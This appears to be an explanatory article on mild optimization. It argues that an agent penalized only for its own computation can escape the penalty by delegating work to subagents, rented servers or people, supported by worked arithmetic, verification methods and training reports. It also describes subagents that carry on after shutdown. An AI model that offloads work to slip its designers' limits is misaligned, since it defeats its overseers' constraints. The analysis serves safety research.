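# Delegating computation to escape a penalty on an AI agent's own thinking

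## Mild optimization and the charge for thinking

Mild optimization means pursuing a goal until the result is good enough, rather than searching for the best possible result. AI safety researchers want this property in AI agents, programs that choose and carry out actions towards a goal, because a capable agent that searches without limit may settle on extreme plans that nobody intended. One way to produce it would be to penalize the agent for the computation it uses. But if the penalty covers only the agent's own computation, the agent can avoid it by having another program, an outside service, a hired person or even a physical process do the computation instead.

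### One pink car

The usual illustration of mild optimization comes from Arbital, a website that hosted explanations of problems in AI alignment (the work of making AI systems do what their designers intend). Its page *Mild optimization* describes a "Task AGI", a very capable general-purpose AI that carries out limited jobs for its users. If someone asks the system to paint one car pink, a mild optimizer paints one car and stops. It does not fill the galaxies with pink cars, and it has no incentive to improve the twentieth decimal place of its score.

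Giving the agent a goal that can be fully achieved is not enough to limit its effort. Suppose its utility function, the rule that assigns a number to each outcome, gives 1 if at least one car is pink and 0 otherwise. A second pink car adds nothing, but the agent is never quite certain that the first car is pink, so it maximizes the probability that at least one is. It ranks a plan with a 0.9999 chance of success above one with a 0.999 chance. If painting every reachable object makes it slightly likelier that one of them is a pink car, the top-ranked plan is to paint everything. More generally, according to Arbital, an agent will use up all the energy in the universe if, for every outcome, it prefers some other outcome that takes one more erg of energy.

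The next remedy is satisficing, the economist Herbert Simon's term for aiming at an acceptable level instead of an optimum. *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (2026) gives the example of a person who stops looking for an apartment when one is good enough. A satisficing car-painter would accept any plan whose expected utility reaches, say, 0.95. It may well settle for a brush and a tin of paint. But the rule also permits a plan with a 0.99999999 chance of success, however much matter that plan consumes, because it sets a minimum without the maximum that mildness requires.

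Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues (2016) make the same point with paper clips in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. In their example, a clever system has to make at least 1,234,567 paper clips with a 99.9% probability of success. The first strategy it considers might be to make as many as is physically possible, and since that would probably meet the target, the system would stop searching. Satisficing therefore gives mild behaviour only where the system finds the easy plans before the extreme ones. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who had suggested satisficing for AI agents, acknowledged this flaw.

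A satisficer that can rewrite itself may also turn itself into a maximizer, because a maximizer meets the threshold too. Such an agent lacks reflective stability, the property of not choosing to become or build an agent that decides differently. The rewrite need not be large, because, as Arbital notes, at many points in a program taking the highest-ranked option is just as easy as taking a random one of the good options.

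Mildness differs from low impact, which concerns how much an agent changes the world. An agent that used every resource it had to reduce its impact to exactly zero would not be mild.

### A price on thinking

A satisficing rule leaves the effort of search free. A self-compute penalty puts a price on it. Write V for the value of the task result, C_A for the amount of computation that agent A itself performs, and λ (lambda) for the price per unit. The agent then maximizes

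V − λC_A

The penalty is the second term. It grows with the agent's own computation and with no one else's.

Because searching for a better plan takes computation, a penalty on computation leads the agent to stop searching early. The first rounds of search usually improve the plan a lot. Later rounds improve it less, because there is less room for improvement, but the penalty for each round stays the same. Once the expected gain from another round is smaller than the penalty, the agent scores higher by acting on the plan it has.

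In the pink car example, with invented numbers, a short search might find a plan with a 0.999 chance of success, and a thousand more units of computation would raise that to 0.9999, a gain of 0.0009. If the penalty λ is 0.00001 per unit, the extra search incurs a penalty of 0.01, about eleven times the gain, so the agent stops searching and paints the car. If λ were zero, it would keep searching.

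This agent is still a maximizer. It works out its good-enough threshold from the penalty on thinking, so nobody has to write the threshold in. Kinniment (2022), in *Exploring Mild Behaviour in Embedded Agents*, demonstrates this in a small model where a larger penalty for each draw lowers the quality at which the agent should stop drawing (the next section works through the version with slot-machine tickets). She compares the agent to living things. Greater cleverness would always help an animal if thinking used no resources, but it does use them, and people satisfice when they choose among many options.

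The same trade-off appears in work unrelated to safety. *Mechanism-Based Intelligence* (2025), on coordinating many agents, subtracts a cost of planning effort from each agent's utility, and each agent stops planning once the marginal gain no longer exceeds the marginal cost. Kinniment points to a working example in machine learning, Alex Graves's adaptive computation time, in which a neural network outputs the probability that it will continue computing, and training penalizes the time it takes.

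A well-specified penalty on computation might even lead an agent to switch itself off. Kinniment describes an agent that must solve a series of increasingly difficult puzzles and may go back to check its answers. Once it is confident enough, the penalty for further computation outweighs the gain, so it does best to compute as little as possible from then on, which could include shutting down. If the penalty is too high or the puzzles too hard, the best amount of computation may be zero, and the agent gives up at once. So λ needs tuning to the task. Tuning is awkward because a real penalty would probably apply to all the agent's computation, including what it needs to carry out a plan, and would therefore favour simple plans as well as short searches. Kinniment doubts that a straightforward version would make real agents stably mild, though she thinks the direction is worth pursuing.

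The idea predates her post. *Summoning the Least Powerful Genie* (2015), on the discussion forum LessWrong, proposed penalizing computing power in an AI's utility function so that the AI would have an incentive to be as stupid as the job allowed. In its example, an AI is asked for a plan to collect 10,080 paper clips. A second AI, which only makes predictions, estimates each plan's chance of success, and the planning AI tries to find one with a 90% chance in the least time. One reader asked why plans that take less computation should be any safer. The proposer answered that a less powerful intelligence could have come up with them, and that the danger of superintelligence lies in its power. That is a reason to expect fewer exotic plans, but not a guarantee. "Make as many paper clips as possible" takes hardly any thought to come up with, and a penalty on search does nothing to prevent a plan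 that is both extreme and obvious.

### Where the agent ends

The formula treats C_A as if anyone could read it off a meter. Whether they can depends on what counts as the agent.

The question hardly arises in standard theories of rational choice, because they place the agent outside the world it acts on. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) contrasts such an agent with one inside its world. Alexei is playing a video game, and he never has to think about himself because he is not in the game. Emmy lives inside the environment she is trying to improve. She is smaller than it and made of the same kinds of parts, and she can reason about those parts and alter them. Real agents are in Emmy's position, and Demski and Garrabrant call them embedded.

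An embedded agent's thinking is a physical process, such as a program running on a particular chip. Kinniment observes that a utility function over the world can therefore refer to that thinking and penalize it. For the same reason, the agent's computation has no natural boundary. The chip that runs the agent's program and a chip in a data centre on another continent are the same sort of object, and the agent can affect both, so somebody has to decide which computation counts as the agent's.

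That line is the system boundary, which determines which parts of the world count as the agent when its computation is measured. A designer might draw it around one running program, one machine, or everything that runs under one customer's account, and each choice would give a different C_A. Demski and Garrabrant describe a similar choice in decision theory, where an agent with an exact copy of itself may or may not regard the copy's action as its own, depending on how it draws the boundary around "yourself".

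Delegated computation is work done outside the system boundary whose result the agent uses instead of doing its own thinking. A helper is whatever does this work, and helpers vary widely in form.

A subagent is a separate decision-making program that the agent creates or starts to act on its behalf. Software developers now use subagents daily, for example when a coding assistant starts one to read a large set of files and report back a paragraph. *The Orchestrator's Tax* (Garg, 2026) recommends them for "offloading reasoning" that the main agent does not need to hold in its working memory. A helper can also be a tool or service, such as a navigation app that works out a driver's route, or a person, such as an accountant who prepares someone else's tax return. Sometimes a physical process can be a helper too. A gardener can find out which way a yard drains by emptying a bucket of water on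 it and watching, instead of surveying the slope and calculating.

Delegating computation is normal and mostly harmless. Demski and Garrabrant remark that much optimization in practice works by finding something that can itself search for the solution. Taylor and colleagues use rented computing as an example of good behaviour. They suggest that researchers who ask a system for a cure for Parkinson's disease might approve of a plan to rent computing resources for a broad search through possible remedies, and disapprove of one that covers the land with robotic laboratories. But a self-compute penalty that counts only computation on the system's own machine would not penalize the rented search. A designer could extend the penalty to computation elsewhere, but Kinniment notes that it is hard to hold an agent responsible for the thinking of its delegates and successors without also holding it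 responsible for all future human thinking.

### Early statements of the worry

Armstrong (2015), in *The subagent problem is really hard*, points out that turning off an AI achieves little if it has already created subagents that carry on its work. Limits on computation have a similar loophole. If a programmer tells an AI to achieve X within a fixed number of computer cycles, the AI can create a subagent that pursues X without that limit, as long as creating the subagent fits within the limit. The same holds for a cap on energy. Armstrong had in mind a fixed allowance, not a penalty for each unit used, but both have this loophole because they bind only the first agent.

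He also saw that a ban on subagents would need a definition of "subagent", and doubted anyone could supply one. A corporation, an employee, or a pile of rocks with water running through it might qualify, and the rocks could be either conceptual art or a slow computer. A few months later, Armstrong (2016) added in *Tackling the subagent problem* that an imperfect definition gives the AI a reason to build a subagent that falls outside it.

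The 2015 genie proposal raised a similar worry, that the AI might output as its "plan" a lightly modified copy of its own source code without the resource constraint. The proposer suggested hiding the source code from the AI and penalizing long plans, and noted that the copy would need a computer to run on. These obstacles make that escape harder, but they do not help against a service that already exists and is for hire.

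Arbital's concern arose from the Task AGI project. *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI* (Yudkowsky, 2016) describes what it would take to build an AI that serves short-term goals chosen by its users, rather than one that plans for the long term on its own account. It lists mild optimization as a subproblem, with the condition that a mild agent must not approve of building subagents "that optimize harder". Arbital's page on mild optimization explains the condition with a human example. A sufficiently intelligent person who wants to avoid unreasonable effort will at some point get lazy and build an AI to do the work, because that is easier and takes only a bounded amount of effort. Measured by the first agent's effort, building a second, harder optimizer looks mild. Arbital holds that it must not count as mild however little effort it takes, but that building an equally mild second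 agent perhaps could.

Taylor and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute surveyed eight research areas, including mild optimization. They pointed out that nobody yet knew how to measure "optimizing too hard", which makes it difficult to penalize, and that many existing systems were mild only because they were weak. They did not propose a penalty on computation. Instead, they hoped for progress in a related area, removing incentives that almost any goal creates, such as the incentive to acquire resources. If researchers could design systems that do not modify themselves or "outsource computation to the physical world", they wrote, it might be possible to tune a system's capabilities until it could achieve only good-enough results, without worrying that it would acquire more resources and start maximizing. On this view, outsourcing defeats mildness even when there is no penalty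 to avoid, because a system with limited computing power can still get computation done elsewhere.

Two approaches were proposed in 2016. Arbital's would count the optimizing power of whatever an agent builds against the agent, which requires some way of measuring that power. Taylor and colleagues wanted an agent with no reason to use outside computation in the first place, but they knew of no general method for building one. The Arbital page also suggested that the problem would be hard to demonstrate in the machine learning of its day, and recommended theoretical analysis instead. That difficulty has largely gone, because coding agents now routinely delegate reasoning to subagents.

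## Why a charge on its own thinking pays an agent to delegate

Armstrong and Arbital noted that an agent could get round a limit on its own effort, but an agent that maximizes its score will delegate only when delegating scores higher. Under a self-compute penalty, an agent that does all its own thinking scores V − λC_A, where V is the value of its result, C_A is the computation it uses and λ is the penalty per unit. If a helper does the thinking, and the agent spends I units of computation instructing it and K units checking the answer, the agent scores V′ − λ(I + K), where V′ is the value of the result it reaches with the helper's answer.

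The argument that it will be larger has five premises:

1. The penalty counts only C_A, the agent's own computation.
2. A helper's output can replace the agent's thinking.
3. Instructing the helper and checking its answer cost less than doing the work.
4. The agent finds the option of delegating.
5. Nothing else in the objective makes delegating costly.

If all five premises hold, the agent scores higher by delegating. The argument assumes only that the agent picks the plan with the highest score, not that it resents the penalty or means to deceive its designers. Some of the premises are much more secure than others.

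### What the penalty counts and what a helper can replace

By definition, the penalty counts only C_A. A designer would choose such a penalty mainly because it is easy to build. It applies to the steps a network takes while it works on an input, which the people who train the network can count, but they have no such count for a machine that belongs to somebody else. Besides Graves's adaptive computation time, Kinniment mentions two later systems with this kind of penalty, PonderNet and PALBERT.

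A real penalty would probably also cover the computation that carries out a plan, but still only computation inside the system boundary. The agent would then have more to gain from delegating. An agent whose plan includes a long simulation could send the program to a rented server and be penalized only for sending it.

A helper's output can replace the agent's own thinking when the task has a definite input and output, as a sum or a translation does. This is harder when the task depends on background that only the agent has. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, a Google DeepMind paper on how AI agents and people should hand tasks to one another, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) call this dependence contextuality. They note that a delegator can more easily outsource a task that needs no context, even to a helper it trusts little.

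Delegation never brings C_A down to zero, because the agent still has to notice that there is a problem, choose a helper and decide what to do with the reply. But the penalty is meant to make the agent mild by stopping its search for better plans, and searching is one of the easier things to delegate.

### A ticket machine with a helper

A slot machine example from Kinniment's 2022 post shows how a penalty on thinking leads an agent to stop. The player pays c for each ticket, which carries a random number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. She may buy as many tickets as she likes, then cashes in the one with the highest number for that amount. Each ticket stands for a plan, its number for the plan's value, and c for the penalty on the computation needed to think of and evaluate one more plan.

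If the player's best ticket so far is u, the next ticket beats it with probability 1 − u. When it does, it improves on u by (1 − u)/2 on average, because the new number is equally likely to lie anywhere between u and 1. The expected gain from one more ticket is therefore (1 − u)²/2. She should stop once this is less than the price c, which happens when u exceeds 1 − √(2c). At a price of 0.005, for example, she stops at the first ticket above 0.90. At a price above 0.5, she does best to buy none.

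The stopping mark is also her expected score after paying for the tickets. At a price of 0.005 per ticket, the mark is 0.90. One ticket in ten scores above that, so she buys ten on average and pays 0.05. The ticket she cashes in averages 0.95, halfway between 0.90 and 1, which leaves her with an average of 0.90.

Kinniment's machine has no helper, and the calculation here, which adds one, is not hers. If the helper can draw any number of tickets at no charge to the player, it can always return a ticket as close to 1 as she wants. Instructing the helper takes thought, for which she is charged as much as for drawing m tickets. She scores 1 − mc if she delegates and 1 − √(2c) if she plays for herself. Delegating therefore scores higher when mc is less than √(2c), which means when c is below 2/m². Equivalently, she delegates whenever the stopping mark she would set for herself is higher than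 1 − 2/m.

With m = 10, the threshold price is 0.02:

| Price per ticket | Score playing alone | Score delegating | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.90 | 0.95 | Delegate |
| 0.02 | 0.80 | 0.80 | Either |
| 0.045 | 0.70 | 0.55 | Play alone |

Perhaps surprisingly, the player at the machine uses the helper when the price on thinking is low and plays for herself when it is high. When tickets become more expensive she buys fewer of them, so her total spending on her own search rises only with the square root of the price. She cannot cut back on instructing the helper in the same way, so the cost of instructing rises in proportion to the price.

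A designer can therefore deter delegation only with a price high enough to make the agent aim for a lower mark. With m = 10, the player avoids the helper only at prices where she would aim for 0.80 or lower on her own, so no price makes her aim for 0.90 without delegating. This limit falls to 0.50 when the helper is easier to instruct (m = 4) and rises to 0.98 when it is very hard to instruct (m = 100). With m = 2, she delegates at every price at which she would otherwise have bought any tickets.

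A designer who wants a mild agent may accept 0.70, in which case a penalty of 0.045 works as intended. But the penalty has to be above the threshold for the most easily instructed helper the agent can reach, and the designer may not know which helper that is.

The arithmetic also shows that the third premise is stronger than the argument needs. With a penalty of 0.01 per ticket, the player would buy about seven tickets for herself, while instructing the helper takes as much thinking as buying ten. She still delegates, because she scores 0.90 that way and 0.86 alone. In this machine, delegating gives her a higher score as long as instructing takes less than twice the thinking it replaces, because the helper's ticket is better than the one she would have settled for.

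However, the helper has to be good. The advantage of delegating is at most 1/(2m), which it reaches when the charge is 1/(2m²). With m = 10 that maximum is 0.05, so a helper whose best ticket averages less than 0.95 is not worth instructing, whatever the charge. Agents whose helpers are mediocre and laborious to instruct have much less reason to delegate than the table suggests.

Some jobs, such as computing a sum, have only one acceptable result, so the agent cannot save effort by accepting a slightly worse answer. V and V′ are then equal, and λ drops out of the comparison because it multiplies every remaining term. The agent delegates whenever I + K is smaller than C_A, and raising λ does not change that choice unless it makes the agent give up the job altogether.

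### What checking costs

A ticket has its value printed on it, so the player does not have to check the helper's work. Real answers are seldom this easy to check. If checking an answer took as much computation as producing it, an agent that always checked would save no computation by delegating.

Checking some kinds of work takes far less computation than doing them. The standard example is multiplying two matrices, square tables of numbers with n rows and n columns. *A Survey of Interactive Verifiable Computing* (2025) explains that the schoolbook method needs n multiplications, and about as many additions, for each of the n² entries in the product. For n = 1,000, that is a billion multiplications and nearly a billion additions.

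Suppose that a helper returns a matrix C and claims that it is the product of A and B. The mathematician Rūsiņš Freivalds devised a test for such claims in the 1970s:

1. Choose a random list r of n zeros and ones.
2. Multiply B by r, which gives another list of n numbers, and then multiply A by that list.
3. Multiply C by r.
4. Accept C if the two resulting lists are the same.

The test multiplies a matrix by a list of numbers three times, and each of these steps takes n² multiplications and almost as many additions. For n = 1,000, the agent needs 3 million multiplications, about 333 times fewer than the billion it would need to multiply the two matrices itself.

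A correct product always passes the test, but a wrong one can pass by chance. Suppose the true product has rows (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the helper returns rows (0, 1) and (0, 1). With r = (1, 1), both matrices give (1, 1), so the test misses the error. With r = (1, 0), the true product gives (1, 0) and the helper's gives (0, 0), so the test catches it.

A wrong product passes at most half the time. If C is wrong, at least one entry of the difference between AB and C is not zero. With every other number in r fixed, changing the number that multiplies this entry from 0 to 1 changes the result by the size of the error. The result therefore cannot be zero for both values, so at least one of them exposes the helper.

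The agent can make the remaining risk of accepting a wrong product as small as it likes by repeating the test. Alexandrova and Lei (2013), in *CSE525*, notes from a university course on randomized algorithms, show that this risk is at most 1/2^k after k independent runs. Twenty runs bring it below one in a million. For n = 1,000, those twenty runs take 60 million multiplications, about a seventeenth of the billion that the standard method takes to compute the product.

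*Delegating Computation* (Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum, 2017), the full version of a paper first presented in 2008, showed that a very large class of computations, not just matrix multiplication, can be checked with less computation than it takes to run them. A prover runs the computation and claims a result, and a verifier asks the prover random questions about it. The honest prover needs only ordinary, polynomial-time computing power, so the paper is subtitled "Interactive Proofs for Muggles", after the people without magic in the Harry Potter books.

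Their theorem covers computations that a regular, compactly described circuit can perform. A circuit's depth is the length of its longest chain of steps in which each has to wait for the one before. The verifier's running time is proportional to the length of the input, multiplied by a polynomial in the depth and in the logarithm of the circuit's size. If the depth is small, as it is when many processors could share the work, the verifier needs little more time than it takes to read the input. A true claim always passes. A false claim passes with probability at most 1/2, even if a dishonest prover has unlimited computing power, and repetition shrinks that risk as it does in Freivalds' test.

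This suits an agent that uses a helper it knows nothing about. But the theorem guarantees no saving when a computation is one long chain of steps, because its depth is then close to its size. Goldwasser and colleagues report later work by Kalai, Raz and Rothblum that covers every polynomial-time computation, though it relies on cryptographic assumptions. All these proofs establish that the prover ran a computation correctly, so the computation must be specified exactly, which a request such as "find a good plan" does not do.

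In ordinary commerce, the main obstacle is the helper's extra work. *Maverick* (Merbaum, Raeisi et al., 2026) notes that proving a computation was done correctly can take orders of magnitude more computation than the computation itself. It cites a recent system that needs 58.8 seconds on a powerful graphics processor to prove a single word fragment of output from Llama 4, a language model with 400 billion parameters, and about 21 seconds to verify the proof. A client who pays the helper's bills would care a great deal about the 58.8 seconds, but an agent under a self-compute penalty would care only about the 21 seconds, because the prover's work happens outside the system being penalized.

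Merbaum and colleagues avoid most of that extra work by adapting Freivalds' test. Most of a language model's computation consists of multiplying matrices by lists of numbers. The plain test saves nothing on one such multiplication, because multiplying the matrix by a random list takes as much work as the original multiplication. But a trained model's matrices stay the same from one question to the next, so that step can be done once and its result reused for every later check. The client then does the small remaining operations itself and tests what the server returns.

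With this method, a laptop and a modest desktop computer generated text from Qwen3-32B 81 to 270 times faster than they could locally. The laptop also ran the larger Llama 4, which neither machine could run alone, at 7 to 15 tokens (word fragments) per second. An agent built on a language model could in principle use the method to have most of its own reasoning computed elsewhere and verify every step. The check would show that the answer came from the right model, but not that it was correct.

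### Where the agent has to trust the helper

Checks of this kind need little computation because they accept a small chance of error, and certainty may require much more. Bennett, Gajulapalli and colleagues (2024) call it a longstanding challenge to remove the randomness from Freivalds' test while keeping it faster than multiplication. They managed it only where the wrong product differs from the right one in relatively few places. Chen (2026), in *Deterministic Verification and Computation of Real Matrix Products Have the Same Arithmetic*, claims to prove that any method that checks products of real-number matrices with no chance of error needs essentially as many steps, as n grows, as multiplying them. Generative AI developed the core of that proof and Chen invites independent verification, so it is best to treat the result as provisional. Either way, an agent that maximizes expected score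 can accept a one-in-a-million risk of error.

A more serious difficulty is that some answers have no quick check, even a fallible one. Goldwasser and colleagues mention the volunteers who search for very large prime numbers on their home computers. If a volunteer reports that a range contains no prime of the kind they want, the project would like to check this without repeating the search. In a footnote they say that methods for verifying the output of the general-purpose primality tests they have in mind were not significantly faster than rerunning the tests.

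Spot checks do not always help either. In *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) consider an organizer who wants to know whether an AI system's conference schedule is free of conflicts. If the schedule has to meet J requirements and the organizer tests one at random, a faulty schedule fails with probability at least 1/J. With 100 requirements and a single conflict, one test has a 1% chance of finding the conflict, and the organizer would have to check 95 requirements for a 95% chance. Freivalds' test does better because its random list mixes all the entries, so one wrong entry is likely to affect the outcome. Merbaum and colleagues use error-correcting codes to spread a single error over many places, where a few random probes can find it.

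Zhang and colleagues count a check as evidence only if it has a known chance of exposing a false claim, whatever the AI system answers. Asking the helper to explain itself fails this test because a plausible explanation need not describe how the helper reached its answer and may mislead. An agent could still use explanations to decide what to check next.

For much of the work that people would most like to delegate, nobody knows of a check that meets this standard. Tomašev and colleagues put formally verified code and mathematical proofs at one end of a scale, where the delegator needs no trust. Open-ended research is at the other end, where the delegator needs either a trusted helper or resource-intensive supervision. Many tasks lie in between. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, Wei gives the example of naming a Dutch soccer player. A list of famous players would make answers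 easier to check but would often leave some checking to do.

The agent can also skip checking the delegated work when checking would take a lot of its own compute. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a human worker who chooses between doing a task, delegating it to an AI system and checking the output, and delegating it without checking. The worker's own effort, including any checking, reduces their payoff, while the AI system's work barely affects it. An agent under a self-compute penalty is in the same position.

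In one illustration, a worker succeeds at a task 75% of the time and an AI system 65%. The worker gains 8 from a success and loses 6 from a failure, so doing the task by hand is worth 4.5 minus the effort it takes, while delegating it without checking is worth 3.1. A worker who cannot spot the system's errors therefore delegates as soon as the effort exceeds 1.4, even though the system fails more often. The worker switches abruptly from delegating nothing to delegating everything, because utility changes linearly with the share of work delegated.

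The worker's employer may lose when the worker delegates. In Huang and colleagues' model, the employer gains 14 from a success, loses 12 from a failure, and loses 0.3 for each unit of the worker's effort. A task that takes 2 units of effort is worth 6.9 to the employer if the worker does it and 4.9 if the worker delegates it without checking. A designer who penalizes an agent's computation could lose in the same way.

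A self-compute penalty also applies to checking, which is part of the agent's own thinking. In the same model, suppose the worker is fairly good at finding errors (the model's reliability parameter is 1) and the task takes 2 units of effort. The best policy is then to delegate and check hard enough to catch about 59% of the system's errors. If all the worker's effort is penalized twice as heavily, delegating is still best, but the worker catches only about 34%. Both percentages follow from formulas in Huang and colleagues' paper, which does not work through this case. A higher penalty may therefore leave an agent delegating as before but checking its helpers' work less.

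### Costs outside the penalty

Helpers can charge money, take time or leak information, and an agent that cares about any of these has a reason to do its own thinking. If a helper's fee reduces the agent's score by F and the result is equally good either way, the agent scores higher by delegating when the penalty it saves, λ(C_A − I − K), is greater than F. With λ at 0.00001, a job of 1,000 units and 100 units for instructing and checking, the agent saves 0.009, so it will delegate if F is less than that. Here a higher λ does give the agent more reason to delegate, because it increases the saving but not F.

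Whether F is greater than zero depends on what the designer puts in the objective. If the objective contains only a pink car and the agent's own computation, it has no term for money, electricity or other people's time, so the agent would pay any fee it could afford. These resources can still matter indirectly, for instance if the agent needs its budget to buy the paint.

Tomašev and colleagues borrow from economics the idea of transaction costs, the costs of finding, instructing and monitoring someone else. They list the choices open to an AI agent: do the task itself, use a subagent whose abilities it knows fully, use another agent it already trusts, or try one it has never worked with. Each option has its own expected cost and level of confidence. Using a known subagent may involve little negotiation or doubt, so transaction costs deter the agent least from delegating to one.

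A designer can add a term that penalizes delegation. The penalty then no longer covers only the agent's own computation, and the difficulty is deciding what the extra term should count.

### Whether the agent finds the option

Kinniment accepts that an agent could game a penalty on its computation by delegating, and that delegating would be among its best options by its own measure. When a reader asked whether the agent would just build a copy of itself without the constraint, she replied that this problem was the point of her post. She thinks a good measure of efficient thinking would be very difficult, perhaps impossible, to specify, and uses a penalty on computation as an example of a bad one. She argues that even a bad measure may be self-protecting to some degree.

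Her argument starts from the first moment of the agent's operation, when it has not yet delegated anything. The full penalty applies to its thinking and makes the agent mild, so it takes the first good-enough action it finds. If the bar is low and many ordinary actions clear it, the agent will probably settle on one of them before it finds delegation as a way to escape the penalty.

As an invented example, suppose that an agent considers 1,000 possible plans in random order. One plan is to delegate, which clears any bar, and the other 999 have values spread evenly between 0 and 1. If the agent's bar is 0.90, about 100 ordinary plans clear it, so the chance that the agent reaches the delegating plan before any of them is about 1%. If the bar is 0.99, only about ten ordinary plans clear it, and the chance rises to about 9%. If the bar is 0.70, the chance falls to about 0.3%. A higher penalty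 on thinking lowers the bar, so it also makes the agent less likely to reach the delegating plan first by accident.

Kinniment acknowledges the argument's limits. The agent's mildness protects the penalty that produces it, so if one fails, both do. An agent that escapes the penalty completely, even by chance, goes back to full maximization at the next step and would then have no reason to give up its helper.

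The risk therefore accumulates. If the chance of escape is p at every step, the chance of at least one escape in T steps is 1 − (1 − p)^T. With p = 0.01, that is about 63% over 100 steps and almost 100% over 1,000. To keep the risk over 100 steps down to 1%, p would have to be about 0.0001. Kinniment concludes that keeping the agent mild would require a very small chance of escape per step, a limited number of steps or some further technique.

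An agent that escapes part of the penalty by delegating some of its thinking lowers the effective penalty on the rest, so it searches longer at the next step and is more likely to find another way to delegate. In the ticket machine, suppose that the price is 0.045 and that each partial escape halves the effective price. The stopping mark rises from 0.70 to 0.79 after the first escape and to 0.85 after the second. With the 1,000 invented plans, the chance of coming across the delegating plan doubles over those two steps. The effective price also drops to about 0.011, below the 0.02 at which a helper with m = 10 becomes worth instructing, so a player who would have refused this helper at the start would now accept it. Kinniment warns that such cycles could produce sharp changes in behaviour that are hard to anticipate, for example when a designer adjusts the strength of the penalty or when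 the agent's view of the possible rewards changes.

She also notes that the mildness in her model might be reflectively stable by default, because the agent is an ordinary maximizer with no special decision procedure that it might want to replace. In that model, however, the agent incurs a penalty for every plan it considers, and nothing else can consider plans for it. A helper that considers plans without the penalty removes the mildness without changing how the agent decides.

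The argument for self-protection depends most on the assumption that the agent has to happen upon delegation during a search that is itself penalized. In the ticket machine with a helper, the player knows about the helper before she buys a ticket, so searching less does not keep her from using it. An agent whose instructions list a tool that starts a subagent is in the same position. Evidence from deployed systems is needed to show whether such agents do move work to whatever their limits leave out. An agent may also have learned to delegate in training. If it came across delegation in one of many practice tasks under the same penalty, training would have strengthened the habit, and the agent would start its first real task already knowing the option. Kinniment lists the computation used in training among the things she had not yet worked out.

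## What AI agents do when only part of the work is charged

### An agent with nobody to ask

The clearest experiment with a penalty on an agent's own computation used agents that had no helper. In *Toward Agents That Reason About Their Computation* (2025), Orenstein, Chen and colleagues trained programs to play Atari video games by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The standard agent they started from, a Deep Q-Network (DQN), looks at the screen and picks an action 12 times per second of play. Their version could also choose how long to hold each action, so it could decide as rarely as 1.5 times a second. Each decision reduced its reward by a fixed amount.

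For each game, the researchers set the penalty per decision to the average reward that a fully trained DQN earned per decision. A DQN that kept deciding 12 times a second would therefore have no reward left after the penalty. An agent that reached the same score with a third of the decisions would keep two-thirds of its reward.

Across 46 games, the charged agents made 3.6 decisions a second on average. They scored higher than DQN in 75% of the games, and their worst result, in Demon Attack, was 30% below DQN's. In Pong, the agent decided more often just before it had to hit the ball and less often once the ball moved away. In Breakout, it decided more often as the ball sped up and less often while the ball was bouncing behind the wall of bricks.

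Making fewer decisions lowered the agents' scores only when the penalty was high. Orenstein and colleagues tried penalties from a tenth of the original to ten times as much, and the agents made fewer decisions as the penalty rose. This hardly affected the score in Pong, but in Breakout and Asterix the agents gave up points to make fewer decisions. Early in training, the agent also cut back at the original penalty. During its first million decisions in Breakout, it halved its rate of deciding because it could not yet play well enough for the points gained to outweigh the penalty. It decided more often again once it had learned to score.

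A penalty on an agent's own computation can therefore work as intended when the agent cannot get its thinking done elsewhere. At moderate penalties, the agents wasted less computation and mostly played better. This is a useful engineering gain, but it did not make the agents milder, because they did not settle for less.

Even here, the penalty did not cover the computation done by the emulator, the program that runs the game, which keeps drawing frames while the agent holds a button down. The researchers gave both kinds of agent 40 million decisions of training, which for DQN meant 200 million frames. At 3.6 decisions a second, the same number of decisions takes roughly 670 million frames. This is not delegation, because the emulator does no thinking for the agent. The games with the largest savings were also not generally those with the largest gains in score. But Orenstein and colleagues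 warn that designers who give agents richer ways to control their computation must also account for the computation those actions use, unless it is negligible. This applies to calling a subagent, which uses more than a negligible amount.

### Subagents and the longest path

Companies that train language models to direct subagents usually want answers quickly, so they often measure how long a job takes from start to finish instead of how much computation it uses. When several subagents work at once, the job's duration depends on the slowest one.

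*Kimi K2.5* (2026), a technical report by the Kimi team at the Chinese company Moonshot AI, describes a main agent that splits a job into parts and starts subagents to work on them in parallel. The team limits each run, in training and in testing, by a quantity it calls critical steps:

CriticalSteps = Σₜ ( S_main(t) + maxᵢ S_sub,i(t) )

The job proceeds in stages, numbered t. In stage t, the main agent takes S_main(t) steps, usually one, and subagent i takes S_sub,i(t) steps. Because the formula takes the maximum over the subagents, only the subagent that takes the most steps in each stage adds to the count.

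Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent has to look up ten companies and that each takes 12 steps. Working alone, it needs 120 steps and one more to write the answer. If it starts ten subagents instead, each of them needs perhaps 16 steps, because it also has to read its instructions and write a report. The main agent could even start twenty, two for each company, and compare their findings. At 1,000 tokens per step, the three approaches compare as follows:

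| | Working alone | Ten subagents | Twenty subagents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main agent's own steps | 121 | 2 | 2 |
| Critical steps | 121 | 18 | 18 |
| Total steps | 121 | 162 | 322 |
| Total tokens | 121,000 | 162,000 | 322,000 |

With ten subagents, total tokens rise by a third while critical steps fall by 85%. A second set of ten doubles total tokens but leaves critical steps unchanged. The Kimi team notes that subagents bring little benefit under this measure unless they shorten the longest branch. But the second set doesn't add critical steps either, so an agent penalized only for critical steps does better to start it if it makes a correct answer even slightly more likely.

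Critical steps cover more of the work than the main agent's own steps do, since they also count the slowest helper's steps in each stage. The limit on them is fixed, like the one Armstrong had in mind, rather than a penalty per unit, but most of the delegated work still doesn't count toward it.

At first, the measure did not lead the agent to delegate. The Kimi team reports a tendency towards "serial collapse", in which the main agent does all the work itself although it could start subagents. The team therefore added a reward for starting subagents. It also added a reward for subagents that finished their tasks, because the first reward alone encouraged the agent to start many without dividing the work sensibly. Both rewards shrank to zero during training, but the average number of subagents working in parallel still rose, as did accuracy.

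Serial collapse supports one part of Kinniment's argument, that an agent may settle on an ordinary way of working before it discovers the advantage of delegating. The rest of the case supports her critics, because a developer who wants agents to use subagents will make sure they find the option.

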